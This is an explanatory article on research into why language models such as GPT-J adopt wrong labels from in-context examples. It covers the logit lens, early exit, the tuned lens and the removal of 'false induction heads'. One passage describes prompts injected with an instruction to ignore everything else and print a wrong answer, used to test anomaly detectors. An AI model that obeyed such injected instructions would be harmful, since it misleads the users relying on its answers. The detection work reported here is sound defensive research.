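# Interventions that keep language models from adopting errors shown in their context

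## Wrong examples in a prompt and how a repair is measured

A large language model generates text one word at a time by assigning a probability to every possible next word and picking a likely one. People often put a few solved examples before their question, and the model picks up the task from them without any change to its weights, the numbers set during training. This is called in-context learning. If the examples contain wrong answers, the model often gives a wrong answer to match, even on a question it gets right without examples. Several research groups have tried to prevent this by stopping the model's computation early, switching off some of its parts, or shifting its intermediate values.

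Here is a small invented case, a prompt that asks whether film reviews are positive or negative:

| Review | Answer in the prompt |
|---|---|
| A warm, funny film. | Negative |
| I walked out after an hour. | Positive |
| The best thing she has done in years. | Negative |
| Flat jokes and a worse ending. | Positive |
| A dull script, badly acted. | (left blank for the model) |

Without the first four rows, a competent model fills the blank with "Negative", its zero-shot answer, meaning the one it gives with no examples or supporting text. With the four rows, "Positive" becomes much more likely. Each row is a false demonstration, an example whose answer is wrong. Together the rows have permuted labels, meaning that every class consistently gets another class's label. A reader can't tell from the prompt whether its author made a mistake or swapped the labels on purpose, and this ambiguity makes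 repairs harder to judge.

### How the model gets from prompt to answer

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It holds a vector, a long list of numbers, at each token position and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-J, an open model from 2021 with six billion parameters, has 28 layers. Each layer adds to the vector at each position rather than replacing it, and the running total is called the residual stream. The model uses the total after the last layer to predict the next word.

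Each layer contains a feed-forward block, which works on one position at a time, and several attention heads, which carry information from earlier positions to later ones. A head gives each earlier position a weight and adds a weighted mixture of what those positions hold to the current position. At the final blank in the review prompt, for example, one head might give large weights to the four earlier labels and almost none to everything else.

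*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) described the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it makes "sat" more likely. It relies on another head in an earlier layer, which records at each position the token just before it. The induction head uses these records to find and attend to the token that followed the earlier "cat".

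Literal repetition would not explain the film reviews, since no review appears twice. Olsson and colleagues proposed a looser version in which the earlier A only has to resemble the current one. "A dull script" resembles "Flat jokes", which was followed by "Positive", so the head would predict "Positive" again. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) looked for late-layer heads that do this with wrong labels, and named them false induction heads.

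It is less certain how much of in-context learning depends on induction heads. Olsson and colleagues had causal evidence for small attention-only models, but acknowledged that their evidence for large models was mainly correlational. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that several heads in GPT-J with a strong causal effect attend to the answers in the examples but do not act as induction heads on repeated random text. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) treats these heads and induction heads as distinct but correlated. A repair aimed at induction-like copying may therefore miss part of how a wrong example affects the answer.

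Two tools recur in this research. The logit lens reads a prediction off an intermediate layer. Normally the model takes the residual stream after the last layer, rescales it, and multiplies it by an output matrix W, which yields one score (a logit) per token in the vocabulary. The lens applies the same two steps to the vector h after some earlier layer ℓ:

logits at layer ℓ = W · LayerNorm(h at layer ℓ)

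The logit lens reads a model's prediction at intermediate layers and needs no extra training. With the review prompt, it might show "Negative" as more likely than "Positive" in the middle layers, but less likely at the last layer. Halawi and colleagues found that when the examples are false, GPT-J is often more accurate at an intermediate layer than at its last.

The other tool is ablation, which means switching off a component to see what it does. Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero, while mean ablation sets it to its average. The choice matters because part of a head's output may be roughly the same whatever the text, and later layers may depend on that part. Zeroing the head removes this constant part along with the information the experimenter wanted to remove, so accuracy can fall just because the constant part is missing. Halawi and colleagues used zero ablation on their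 heads and listed this as a weakness.

### The harm that Halawi and colleagues measured

Their experiment used 14 text-classification datasets covering sentiment, hate speech, topic, paraphrase, and whether one sentence follows from another. For each model and dataset they drew 1,000 prompts with up to 40 demonstrations. They ran one condition with every label correct and another with the classes cyclically permuted, as in the film reviews, using a new permutation for each prompt. The accuracy gap is accuracy with correct demonstrations minus accuracy with false ones.

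With 40 demonstrations, GPT-J's accuracy averaged over the datasets was about 65% after correct labels and 37% after permuted ones, a gap of 28 points. The gap was 15 points when each label was random and 12 when half the labels were correct and half permuted. A consistent wrong rule therefore lowered accuracy about twice as much as random labels did, and for most datasets the gap grew with more demonstrations. GPT-J had the largest gap of the three models for which the paper tabulates averages. The gap was about 12 points for GPT2-XL, a smaller model whose prompts held at most 20 examples, and about 16 for the larger GPT-NeoX.

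These figures are calibrated accuracies, which correct for language models' tendency to favor certain answers whatever the input. *Calibrate Before Use* (2021) traced this bias to three sources, namely labels that are frequent in the prompt, labels near its end, and words that were common in the training data. Suppose a model gives "Positive" a probability of about 0.8 for good reviews and 0.6 for bad ones. Because "Positive" always wins, the model's raw accuracy on a balanced test is 50%, even though it separates good reviews from bad. Halawi and colleagues count a two-class answer as correct when the right label gets a higher probability than that label's median over the dataset. Here the median is about 0.7, so the model scores 100%. With m classes the threshold is the (m − 1)/m quantile, so with four topics the right label's probability must be in the top quarter of that label's probabilities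 over the dataset.

Calibrated accuracy, which uses a threshold set from the whole test set, varies less across wordings of the prompt. But it is further from what a user would see, because a single question provides no test set from which to choose a threshold. A gain in calibrated accuracy is evidence that the model's probabilities carry better information, but its printed answers may improve by less.

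Accuracy can fall because the model copies the wrong rule or because contradictory examples confuse it. Two-label tasks can't distinguish these causes, since any error is also the permuted answer. On the nine datasets with more than two labels, Halawi and colleagues computed a permuted score, which is how often the model picks the wrong label that the permutation assigns to the input's class. They divided it by the rate expected from random guessing, which is 25% in a four-class task. A confused model would scatter its errors over all the wrong labels. GPT-J's permuted score rose steadily, doubling by 40 demonstrations, and the model came to favour the permuted label over the others, which shows that it was copying the wrong rule.

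### Whether newer models still do it

GPT-J is an older model that was not trained for conversation, but small chat models of a later generation show the same weakness. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, found that a single flipped example lowered the scores of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on sentiment tasks by 5 to 10 points, and eight lowered them by more than 40. Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, report that one corrupted example substantially lowers performance on tasks where the model must infer a rule.

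The closest test on frontier models is in *When Context Misleads* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Each of its 3,500 prompts contains a false rule, demonstrations that support it, and a question about the real world. In one prompt, the false rule is that force equals mass times final velocity divided by time, and three worked examples follow. The question is what the actual average net force is on a 4 kg object that speeds up from 12 to 18 m/s in 3 seconds. The correct answer is 8 newtons, while the false rule gives 24. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the real answer in 50% of cases and the false rule's answer in 40%. Gemini 3.5 Flash followed the false rule in 82% of cases, and the other four models did so in 50 to 57%.

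The questions ask for the actual value, though a user who presents a private theory may want to see it applied. The examples seem to influence the answers more than the stated rule does. In base versions of Qwen3, which have no chat training, deleting the examples raised the share of real answers (among those that matched either rule) by about 30 points, while deleting only the stated rule raised it by 7.5.

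Step-by-step reasoning does not obviously help. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (with a limited thinking budget) 43 spatial-reasoning problems, each with a wrong answer. Accuracy dropped by an average of 39% when the wrong answer came from the user and 37% when it appeared as the model's own earlier reply. The wrong answers were suggestions rather than sets of examples, so this evidence is only indirect. *From Harm to Help* (2025) reports that reasoning models often copy a worked example's intermediate steps, and sometimes its conclusion, when the example shares much of its wording with the question. None of these tests used a long run of swapped labels on a frontier model, so the 0.28 on GPT-J has no exact modern counterpart.

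### Four numbers for judging a repair

The accuracy gap is the obvious thing to shrink, and by itself it is a poor target. Judging a repair takes four measurements, each with the intervention switched on and again with it off:

1. Accuracy with false demonstrations, which the repair should raise.
2. Accuracy with correct demonstrations, which it should leave alone.
3. Zero-shot accuracy. For the unmodified model this is what a user gets by deleting the examples. With the intervention on, it shows whether the method has damaged the model's parametric knowledge, meaning what it learned in training.
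4. Accuracy on tasks where the prompt defines an unusual rule that the user wants followed, such as a company's own codes for sorting complaints.

Hypothetical percentages show why the gap is not enough. Method A makes the model ignore its examples entirely. Method B makes the model copy wrong labels less but leaves most of its other use of the examples intact. The unusual-rule task has two possible answers, so guessing scores 50%.

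| | False examples | Correct examples | Accuracy gap | Zero-shot | Unusual rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 40 | 80 | 40 | 60 | 85 |
| Method A | 60 | 60 | 0 | 60 | 50 |
| Method B | 58 | 79 | 21 | 60 | 82 |

Method A closes the gap completely and scores two points higher than Method B on prompts with false examples. It also eliminates in-context learning, so deleting the examples would give the same result. How bad that is depends on how often examples are wrong. If a share p of prompts contain false examples and the rest contain correct ones, average accuracy is 80 − 40p for the unmodified model, 79 − 21p for Method B, and 60 for Method A. Method B beats the unmodified model once more than about one prompt in twenty contains false examples. Method A beats the unmodified model only when more than half do, and it beats Method B only when more than nine in ten do. A method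 can also close the gap by lowering accuracy on correct examples to 40.

Krishna Kumar reports all four numbers for an unmodified model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews. The model scored 90.4% zero-shot, 92.5% with eight correct examples and 47.4% with eight with flipped labels. In the flipped condition, 52.6% of its answers matched the flipped rule. The last two figures add up to 100% because they are the same answers marked with opposite keys. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) flips labels in a similar way but counts a model as successful when it adopts them.

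No method can match both keys on the same prompt. A repair that raised the 47.4 to 90 would lower the 52.6 to 10. The fourth number is informative only if it comes from different prompts, which either include a statement that the rule is intended or use labels with no prior meaning.

Wrong examples can raise accuracy above the zero-shot level. On a dataset where the model must decide whether two questions mean the same thing, the Llama model scored 40.6% with no examples and 71.6% with eight flipped ones, so discarding the examples would have lowered its accuracy by 31 points. Krishna Kumar suggests that even corrupted examples carry some useful signal about the task when the model starts out weak.

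## Stopping at a fixed layer

If wrong labels take effect late in the computation, the simplest repair is to stop before they do. This method, called early exit, uses the logit lens to read an answer from a chosen layer and discards whatever the later layers would have added. Halawi and colleagues tried it on eleven models. In GPT-J, it raised accuracy by about ten points when the labels in the context were permuted and lowered it by one and a half points when they were correct. In GPT-NeoX, it had almost no effect.

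### How accuracy changes from layer to layer

The logit lens gives the prediction the full model would make if every later layer added zero. It uses the model's output matrix and has no trained parts of its own, so when it gives correct answers, the layer already holds them in the form the model uses at the end. A classifier trained on the layer's activations could learn the task from its training labels, and its accuracy would then be weak evidence about the model.

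Eight of the models had only ordinary pretraining: GPT-J, GPT2-XL, GPT-NeoX, Llama-2-7B and four sizes of Pythia, a family of research models. The other three are GPT-J, GPT2-XL and GPT-NeoX with further training to follow instructions. The researchers added two toy tasks to the 14 classification datasets. In one, called Unnatural, the model classifies words such as "onions" and "hockey" as plants/vegetables, sports or animals. The other is SST-2, the film-review dataset, with the labels "A" and "B" in place of "Positive" and "Negative".

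With correct demonstrations, accuracy tends to rise with depth. With permuted labels, it rises similarly through the early layers and then falls. Halawi and colleagues call the point where the two accuracies diverge the critical layer, and locate it where the gap between them first reaches half its final size. The critical layer is between layers 13 and 14 in GPT-J on all but two datasets, at layer 9 in Pythia-6.9B, and somewhere between layers 13 and 17 in Llama-2-7B. After that point the model is overthinking, meaning that an intermediate layer answers more accurately than the last one.

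*When Less Compute Is More* (2026) describes a similar effect outside language, in transformers built to spot outliers in a set of data points. As the experimenters put more known outliers into the context, the models got worse at detecting new ones, and exiting at the best layer helped more. The proposed explanation is that every layer mixes the context in again, so the contamination builds up with depth. This hypothesis concerns a different kind of model, and the best layer was chosen by an oracle that had access to the right answers.

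### What the exit gains and what it costs

Halawi and colleagues tabulated calibrated accuracy for three models, averaged over the 14 datasets. In the table, "late" means after layer 16 of 28 in GPT-J, layer 30 of 48 in GPT2-XL, and layer 32 of 44 in GPT-NeoX. Early exit means removing the late layers entirely. The last column is the accuracy gap.

| Model | Part removed | Permuted labels (%) | Correct labels (%) | Gap (points) |
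|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | Nothing | 37.4 | 65.5 | 28.1 |
| | Late attention heads | 47.6 | 64.5 | 16.9 |
| | Late feed-forward blocks | 38.0 | 65.8 | 27.9 |
| | Late layers | 47.7 | 64.0 | 16.3 |
| GPT2-XL | Nothing | 42.0 | 54.2 | 12.2 |
| | Late attention heads | 46.1 | 54.1 | 8.0 |
| | Late feed-forward blocks | 42.9 | 52.5 | 9.6 |
| | Late layers | 44.6 | 53.7 | 9.1 |
| GPT-NeoX | Nothing | 45.2 | 61.7 | 16.5 |
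| | Late attention heads | 44.4 | 60.9 | 16.4 |
| | Late feed-forward blocks | 44.8 | 56.8 | 12.0 |
| | Late layers | 46.1 | 62.2 | 16.1 |

For GPT-J, the early exit shrinks the gap between correct and false demonstrations from 28.1 points to 16.3, a 42% reduction. Of the 11.8 points closed, 10.3 come from better answers after false demonstrations and 1.5 from worse answers after correct ones. If a share p of prompts have permuted labels and the rest have correct ones, the exit improves answers on average when 10.3p exceeds 1.5(1 − p), which means p is above about 13%.

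Stopping at layer 16 leaves more than half the gap. That layer is two or three layers past the critical layer, so the wrong labels have already had some effect. Stopping earlier would avoid more of this effect, but accuracy is generally lower at earlier layers, whatever the labels are.

The other two models gain much less. The exit closes 26% of GPT2-XL's gap, with a gain of 2.7 points after permuted labels, and 2% of GPT-NeoX's, with a gain of 0.9. Each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the difference between two independent accuracies would have a standard error of about 2.1. GPT-J's gain is nearly five times that error, GPT2-XL's is 1.3 times and GPT-NeoX's is 0.4 times. The full model and the exit were probably tested on the same prompts, which would make the error on the difference smaller, but a gain of under one point for GPT-NeoX is still of little practical use.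 Size does not explain the pattern, since GPT-J is the middle one of the three.

Halawi and colleagues also report that exiting at the critical layer improves accuracy on a majority of datasets in every model, even when the demonstrations are correct. The averages above don't show this improvement for GPT-J or GPT2-XL. Both results can be true because the exit layers in the table are not the critical layers, and larger losses on a few datasets can outweigh small gains on most of them in an average.

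### Why attention does most of the damage

In GPT-J, switching off only the late attention heads gives 47.6% accuracy after permuted labels, almost the same as the full exit. Switching off only the late feed-forward blocks (MLPs) gives 38.0%, barely above the untouched model. The model forms its answer at the last position of the prompt, and only attention can bring in information from the earlier positions, where the wrong labels are. Switching off the late heads therefore stops the late layers from getting any more information from the demonstrations, while switching off the late feed-forward blocks leaves the heads copying labels as before.

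The model therefore picks up the errors through attention, but this does not explain why the late heads matter so much. Halawi and colleagues conjecture that the model encodes whether a demonstration's label fits its input only after the critical layers. If so, a head in layer 20 could read from an earlier "Positive" in the film-review prompt that this label followed a bad review. That information would not yet be available to a head in layer 8.

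The other two models fit this account less well. In GPT2-XL, removing the late heads works better than removing whole layers, closing 35% of the gap while lowering accuracy after correct labels by 0.1 points. In GPT-NeoX, removing the late heads does not change the gap. Removing its late feed-forward blocks shrinks the gap to 12 points, the smallest for that model, but only because accuracy after correct labels falls by five points. Accuracy after permuted labels also falls slightly. Halawi and colleagues limit their claim about late heads to the cases where overthinking is most pronounced, especially GPT-J, the model in which they then looked for individual heads.

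### How often the exit helps

Exiting early can improve the average over 14 datasets and still do worse than the full model on some of them. Halawi and colleagues therefore also fixed one exit layer for each of the eleven models and counted the datasets, this time including the two toy tasks, on which exiting there beat the full model after incorrect demonstrations.

| Model | Exit after layer | Datasets on which the exit is better (of 16) |
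|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 19 | 16 |
| GPT-J | 16 | 15 |
| GPT-NeoX | 27 | 14 |
| GPT2-XL | 36 | 13 |
| GPT-J, instruction-tuned | 17 | 13 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 13 | 12 |
| GPT2-XL, instruction-tuned | 7 | 12 |
| Pythia-410M | 14 | 11 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 5 | 11 |
| Pythia-12B | 16 | 11 |
| GPT-NeoX, instruction-tuned | 32 | 11 |

Stopping at the fixed layer is better in 139 of 176 comparisons (79%). The advantage is most consistent in Llama-2-7B, which was trained on far more text for its size than the older models. The researchers therefore argue that too little training does not cause overthinking. Training a model to follow instructions does not remove the effect either.

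The counts at the bottom of the table are weaker evidence than they look. If the exit made no difference, 11 or more wins out of 16 would still happen about 10% of the time, and four models have exactly 11. The counts also don't reflect the size of each win. GPT-NeoX has 14 wins, but its average gain at the exit layer in the earlier table is under one point.

Exiting early also helps with other kinds of bad prompt. It beat the full model on average when the labels were random and when half were correct and half permuted. As the share of wrong labels in GPT-J's prompts rises from 20% to 80%, the accuracy curves move smoothly from the all-correct case towards the all-wrong one. In a preliminary test on eight tasks, Halawi and colleagues added an instruction to GPT-NeoX's prompts to ignore everything else and print "NONE". Exiting at layer 20 outperformed the full model, and sometimes the model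 with no examples.

Without calibrated scoring, GPT-J's accuracy at early layers is much noisier and is at the baseline on some datasets, but overthinking still appears on most datasets.

### Labels that mean nothing without the examples

Whether the effect appears depends on the wording of the prompt. Halawi and colleagues tried 15 formats on SST-2. In ten, accuracy after false demonstrations rises through the layers and then declines. In four it does not follow this pattern, and in one the model performs poorly regardless of the labels.

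The ten formats where the effect appears have something in common. In every one of them the model answers with a word that itself expresses sentiment, either "positive" and "negative" or "good" and "bad". The four without the effect use other answers:

- "Yes" or "No" to the question "Positive Review?"
- "True" or "False" after "Positive:"
- "5" or "0" after "Stars:"
- "5" or "0" in a sentence about how many stars a friend would give the film

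In the format that fails throughout, the reviewer says "I liked the movie" or "I hated the movie". Fifteen wordings of one dataset are limited evidence, but they suggest that the middle layers are good at linking a review to a word with the same feeling, and less good at working out what "Yes" or "5" means in a particular prompt.

The test with the labels "A" and "B" is the extreme case. An intermediate layer again does better than the last one when the demonstrations are incorrect, but stopping there does not score above chance, as it does with "Positive" and "Negative". Halawi and colleagues ran this test to check whether the model treats permuted labels as merely new names for the classes. If it did, its layer-by-layer predictions would look the same for meaningful and meaningless labels, and they don't.

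The same test shows a drawback of stopping at a fixed layer. Only the demonstrations define whether "A" means a good review or a bad one, so a prompt that swaps the two meanings is as legitimate as one that doesn't. If the model has no prior preference between the letters, the two prompts are mirror images, and chance accuracy after one implies chance accuracy after the other. Predictions from the exit layer then reflect nothing the examples showed about what the letters mean. A company that defines its own complaint codes by example would have the same problem. The recovery on SST-2 comes from what the model already associates with "Positive" and "Negative", and exiting early can recover only answers that the model's parametric knowledge supplies.

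### Choosing the layer

Halawi and colleagues describe no separate data for choosing the exit layer. They appear to have chosen it from the accuracy curves for the same datasets on which they report the gain. The chosen layer also varies within a model. For GPT2-XL the averages use layer 30 and the counts use layer 36, and for GPT-NeoX the layers are 32 and 27. Across models, the exit ranges from layer 7 of 48 in the instruction-tuned GPT2-XL to layer 36 of 48 in the original GPT2-XL, so a rule such as "stop a little past the middle" would be far off for some of them.

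Choosing the layer this way inflates the result, because the highest point on a noisy curve is partly high by luck. GPT-J's gain is too large for luck to explain, at about seven times the standard error of a single accuracy estimate. Its critical layer also falls in the same place on nearly every dataset, so a layer chosen on sentiment data would probably work for topic classification too. For GPT-NeoX, picking the best of several nearby layers could produce a gain of 0.9 points even if none were better than the final layer. A cleaner test would pick the layer on half the datasets and report accuracy on the others. Choosing the layer in hindsight is good enough for studying how the computation unfolds, which was the researchers' purpose, but anyone who wanted to deploy early exit would need labelled data for each new model.

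*Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (2025) reports that early layers often give wrong answers with high confidence, so it allows exits only in the second half of its 32-layer models. It describes the halfway point as an empirical choice that may need to change for other applications.

### A trained lens for models the plain one cannot read

The logit lens fails on some models. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that on BLOOM and OPT-125M, two other open models, the lens's top prediction in more than half the layers is often the token the model last read. On GPT-Neo, an earlier relative of GPT-J, the lens gives no sensible predictions until close to the final layer.

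The reason is easiest to see by writing out the full model's output in terms of an intermediate layer:

final logits = W · LayerNorm(h at layer ℓ + everything the later layers add)

The logit lens replaces the second term with zero. If the later layers add roughly the same large vector whatever the text, zero is a poor stand-in, for the same reason that zeroing an attention head can do more harm than setting it to its average. The model may also represent the same information along different directions at different depths, and the output matrix fits only the last layer's. The tuned lens corrects for both:

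logits at layer ℓ = W · LayerNorm(A · h at layer ℓ + b)

Each layer has its own matrix A, which changes the directions, and its own vector b, which stands in for the missing constant. Belrose and colleagues fit them on ordinary text to match the lens's prediction as closely as possible to the last layer's. They use no task labels, so the lens can't learn to classify reviews. Fitting a full set takes under an hour on a machine with eight GPUs. A lens fitted on a base model also works on a chat model derived from it. One fitted on LLaMA-13B worked nearly as well on Vicuna-13B as one fitted on Vicuna itself, so applying early exit to a chat model may not require training a separate lens.

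Belrose and colleagues used this lens to repeat the false-demonstration experiment on BLOOM-560M and on GPT-Neo with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters. For most models and tasks, some earlier layer is more accurate than the last one after incorrect demonstrations. On SICK, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy in all three models peaks at 40 to 45% at an early layer and falls to chance at the last, about 33% with three possible answers. The lens gets these results even though it is trained to match the last layer's output, presumably because the intermediate state does not yet contain what the late layers will take from the demonstrations.

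This extends the finding to two more model families, but all three models are small, and the peak is again at the best layer chosen in hindsight. Halawi and Steinhardt also co-wrote the paper, so the replication isn't fully independent.

The same lens may help decide when to exit, and exiting only on suspicious prompts would avoid the loss on good ones. Belrose and colleagues gave Pythia-12B nine multiple-choice tasks, with and without an added instruction to ignore everything else and print a wrong answer. They trained standard outlier detectors on the layer-by-layer predictions from normal prompts only. On five of the nine tasks, the detectors separated attacked prompts from normal ones almost perfectly. An existing method that uses only a middle layer's activations did at least as well on all but one task, so the layer-by-layer record may not be necessary. Permuted labels may be harder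 to detect than an inserted command, since every line of such a prompt looks normal.

Newer models can also need a fitted lens. Kaplan (2026, *One Size Does Not Fit All*) applied the output matrix directly to layer 12 of the 24-layer Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. The top prediction was among the full model's likely next tokens about 1% of the time or less, compared with 61 to 78% with a fitted matrix. This makes the plain lens a risky default, but it doesn't prove that Halawi and colleagues' method would fail on Qwen2.5, because matching the full model over its whole vocabulary is harder than ranking two labels.

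### Answers longer than one word

Each classification task in these experiments requires only one prediction, in which the model ranks a few labels to fill a blank at the end of the prompt. Most uses of a language model require many tokens in a row, and each new token becomes part of the context for the next.

Kaplan tested stopping at a fixed layer for every token, aiming to speed models up rather than correct them. He read each token from layer 12 of a 24-layer model, through a matrix trained to imitate the full model. The text stayed coherent for a median of about eight tokens. Its perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the text is under the full model, was 178, against 1.70 for the full model's own output. If 70% of the early tokens were ones the full model might have produced, the chance of eight acceptable tokens in a row would be 0.7 to the eighth power, or about 6%. An unacceptable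 token also gives the matrix a kind of text it never saw in training, so the next token is more likely to be bad. To test this explanation, Kaplan retrained the matrix on the system's own degenerate output. Perplexity fell to 16, but the text still stayed coherent for only about nine tokens. Running the full network on every second or fourth token did not keep the text coherent either.

Letting the model run its remaining layers whenever the early prediction is unsure keeps the text readable, but answers can still be wrong. Kaplan gave three models 60 arithmetic word problems each, and all three solved every problem when run in full. With an exit at half depth and this fallback, they solved 10, 12 and 28. A stricter confidence threshold raised the scores to 11, 34 and 40. In one problem a car travels 75 miles on 5 gallons, and the early-exit system wrote a plausible introduction and then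 gave the distance as 1,000 miles. Such a response has about 200 tokens, of which perhaps five contain the answer, so a measure that averages over all of them barely reflects the error. None of Kaplan's prompts contained false examples, so his results measure how much accuracy is lost by exiting early on ordinary prompts. That loss is far larger than the 1.5 points GPT-J lost on classification.

One compromise is to correct only the first token and let the full model write the rest. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (Ruscio and Thompson, 2026) gives indirect evidence against this. They tested eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on 500 factual questions each. When a model failed to rank the right first token highest, they edited its final state to give that token as much support as right answers typically get. The model then produced the right first token in 83 to 93% of these cases, but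 the full correct answer in only 31 to 38%. Some first tokens fit more than one name, so a model pushed to begin with "New" can still name the wrong city.

Their edit isn't a usable repair because it needs the correct answer in advance, and the questions came with three correct examples rather than false ones. It is still a generous test of the first-token idea, because it supplies the right token, which an early exit would have to find by itself. An early exit often could not do so, since under the logit lens the right first token outscored similar wrong answers somewhere in the middle layers in only 23 to 42% of the failures. If the prompt contained false demonstrations, the full model would also take over again at the second token with those demonstrations still in its context.

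## Removing five copying heads from GPT-J

Removing all the late layers, or all the attention heads in them, presumably also removes many heads that have nothing to do with copying labels. GPT-J has 448 heads, 16 in each of its 28 layers, and 192 of them come after layer 16. Halawi and colleagues therefore looked for the few heads that do most of the copying. They set the outputs of five heads, about 1% of the total, to zero and repeated the test on the 14 classification datasets. The accuracy gap shrank by 38.9% on average, and accuracy after correct demonstrations fell by about 1.3 points.

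### What counts as a false induction head

A false induction head has three properties. It is label-attending, meaning that it puts most of its attention on the labels of earlier examples. It is class-sensitive, meaning that it attends more to labels that follow inputs of the same class as the current input. It is label-promoting, meaning that its output raises the probability of the labels it attends to.

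Here is an invented prompt in the style of Unnatural, a toy dataset of plants/vegetables, sports and animals. The labels are permuted, so every plant is labelled "sport", every sport "animal" and every animal "plant/vegetable". The model has to label "carrot". The last two columns show how much two imaginary heads attend to each label from the blank at the end.

| Word | Label in the prompt | Head A | Head B |
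|---|---|---|---|
| onions | sport | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| hockey | animal | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| horse | plant/vegetable | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| tomato | sport | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| tennis | animal | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| eagle | plant/vegetable | 0.02 | 0.13 |

Each head's remaining attention goes to other words in the prompt. Halawi and colleagues combine the first two properties in a prefix-matching score:

PM = (attention to labels of same-class examples) − (attention to labels of other examples) / (number of classes − 1)

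"Carrot" is a plant, so the same-class examples are "onions" and "tomato". Head A puts 0.35 + 0.30 = 0.65 on their labels and 0.04 + 0.03 + 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.14 on the others. There are two other classes, so its score is 0.65 − 0.14/2 = 0.58. Head B puts 0.26 on the same-class labels and 0.52 on the others, which gives 0.26 − 0.52/2 = 0. When the classes are equally common, the other two have twice as many labels, so dividing by two gives a score of zero to a head that treats all labels alike. A head that attends to the words "onions" and "tomato" and ignores the labels also scores zero. The highest possible score is 1, and the lowest with three classes is −0.5.

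The formula depends on the true classes of the inputs, not on whether the labels are right. If the prompt had correct labels and Head A kept the same attention pattern, it would still score 0.58, but it would promote the right answer, "plant/vegetable". So "false" describes what the head does when the labels are wrong, and the same head can help when they are right. Removing it may do little harm after correct demonstrations because the model can often reach the right answer from its parametric knowledge.

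In GPT-J, GPT2-XL and GPT-NeoX, the scores are low in the early layers and rise around the critical layers, where accuracy after correct demonstrations diverges from accuracy after false ones. This is only a correlation, so the researchers then removed heads.

### The experiment

Halawi and colleagues ranked GPT-J's heads by their average prefix-matching score on Unnatural prompts with incorrect labels, and zeroed the top five. They then measured accuracy on the 14 other datasets. This was a fairer test than the one they used for early exit, because these datasets played no part in choosing the heads. As a control, they also zeroed five randomly chosen heads.

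The table gives the averages over the 14 datasets for three kinds of false demonstration.

| Labels in the false demonstrations | Reduction in the accuracy gap | Change in accuracy after correct demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| All permuted | 38.9% | −1.3 points |
| Half correct, half permuted | 15.1% | −2.4 points |
| Random | 31.5% | −1.6 points |

The last column varies even though every row uses the same kind of prompt for the correct demonstrations. The researchers probably drew new prompts each time, so the spread from 1.3 to 2.4 gives a rough idea of the noise.

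These percentages are averages of each dataset's own percentage, so a dataset with a tiny gap counts as much as one with a large gap. As a rough guide, 38.9% of GPT-J's average 28-point gap is about 11 points. Of these, 1.3 come from worse answers after correct demonstrations, and the remaining gain of nearly 10 points comes from better answers after permuted ones. By this estimate, removing the heads improves overall accuracy once about 12% of prompts have permuted labels. The early exit has a similar threshold of 13% but removes far more of the model.

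When only half the labels are wrong, the gap between accuracy after correct demonstrations and accuracy after half-wrong ones starts at 12 points. Removing the heads closes 15.1% of that gap, or less than 2 points. Since accuracy after correct demonstrations falls by 2.4 points, accuracy after half-wrong ones does not rise on these averages. One explanation is that a head that copies the labels of similar examples copies correct labels as well as wrong ones, so removing it also discards useful evidence when half the examples are correct.

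Removing random heads instead widened the average gap by 16.5% when half the labels were wrong and by 18.7% when the labels were random. Nearly all of this comes from RTE, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. The gap on RTE widened by more than 200% in both settings, which can happen only if it was very small to begin with, and a 218% widening on one of 14 datasets adds about 16 percentage points to the average. A fairer summary is that removing random heads did little. The random heads also come from all layers, while the five chosen heads are concentrated in the later ones. Five random late heads, or five late heads that attend equally to labels of every class, would have been a harder test.

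### Where it helps and where it costs

The average hides large differences between datasets. The table shows seven of the 14, with permuted labels.

| Dataset | Task | Reduction in the gap | Change after correct demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | Does one sentence follow from another? | 95% | +1.9 points |
| Financial Phrasebank | Sentiment of financial news | 33% | +2.3 points |
| AGNews | News topic | 32% | +2.4 points |
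| DBpedia | Topic of an encyclopedia entry | 32% | +2.1 points |
| Ethos | Hate speech | 29% | −6.0 points |
| TREC | Type of question | 20% | −5.9 points |
| SICK | Does one sentence follow from another? | 15% | −3.6 points |

Removing the five heads closes about a third of the gap on the two news datasets and DBpedia, without lowering accuracy after correct demonstrations. On Ethos and TREC, it lowers that accuracy by about six points. Each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so a two-point change on a single dataset could easily be chance, but a six-point drop is unlikely to be.

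Removing the heads also works less well on SICK and Ethos when half the labels are wrong, widening the gap by 20% on SICK and by 5% on Ethos. It does not shrink the gap on Ethos with random labels either. On AGNews, by contrast, it shrinks the gap by 47% when half the labels are wrong, more than when all of them are.

Task type does not explain the pattern, because RTE and SICK are nearly the same task but are at opposite ends of the table. Results also differ among the three topic and question datasets. Anyone removing these heads for a new task would have to measure the effect there first, because the average over the 14 datasets would be a poor guide.

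On MRPC, where the model decides whether two sentences mean the same thing, removing the five heads shrank the gap with random labels by 116%, so the modified model did slightly better after random labels than after correct ones. Removing random heads shrank the same gap by 47%. These results again suggest that the gap was too small to measure well.

### Whether the heads promote the wrong label

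The prefix-matching score measures where a head attends, not what it writes into the residual stream. A head could attend to "sport" and use it for some other purpose. To check the third property, Halawi and colleagues applied the logit lens to each head's output alone, which shows how much that output raises or lowers each token's score. They then subtracted the increase for the correct label from the increase for the permuted label, so a head that changes both equally gets zero.

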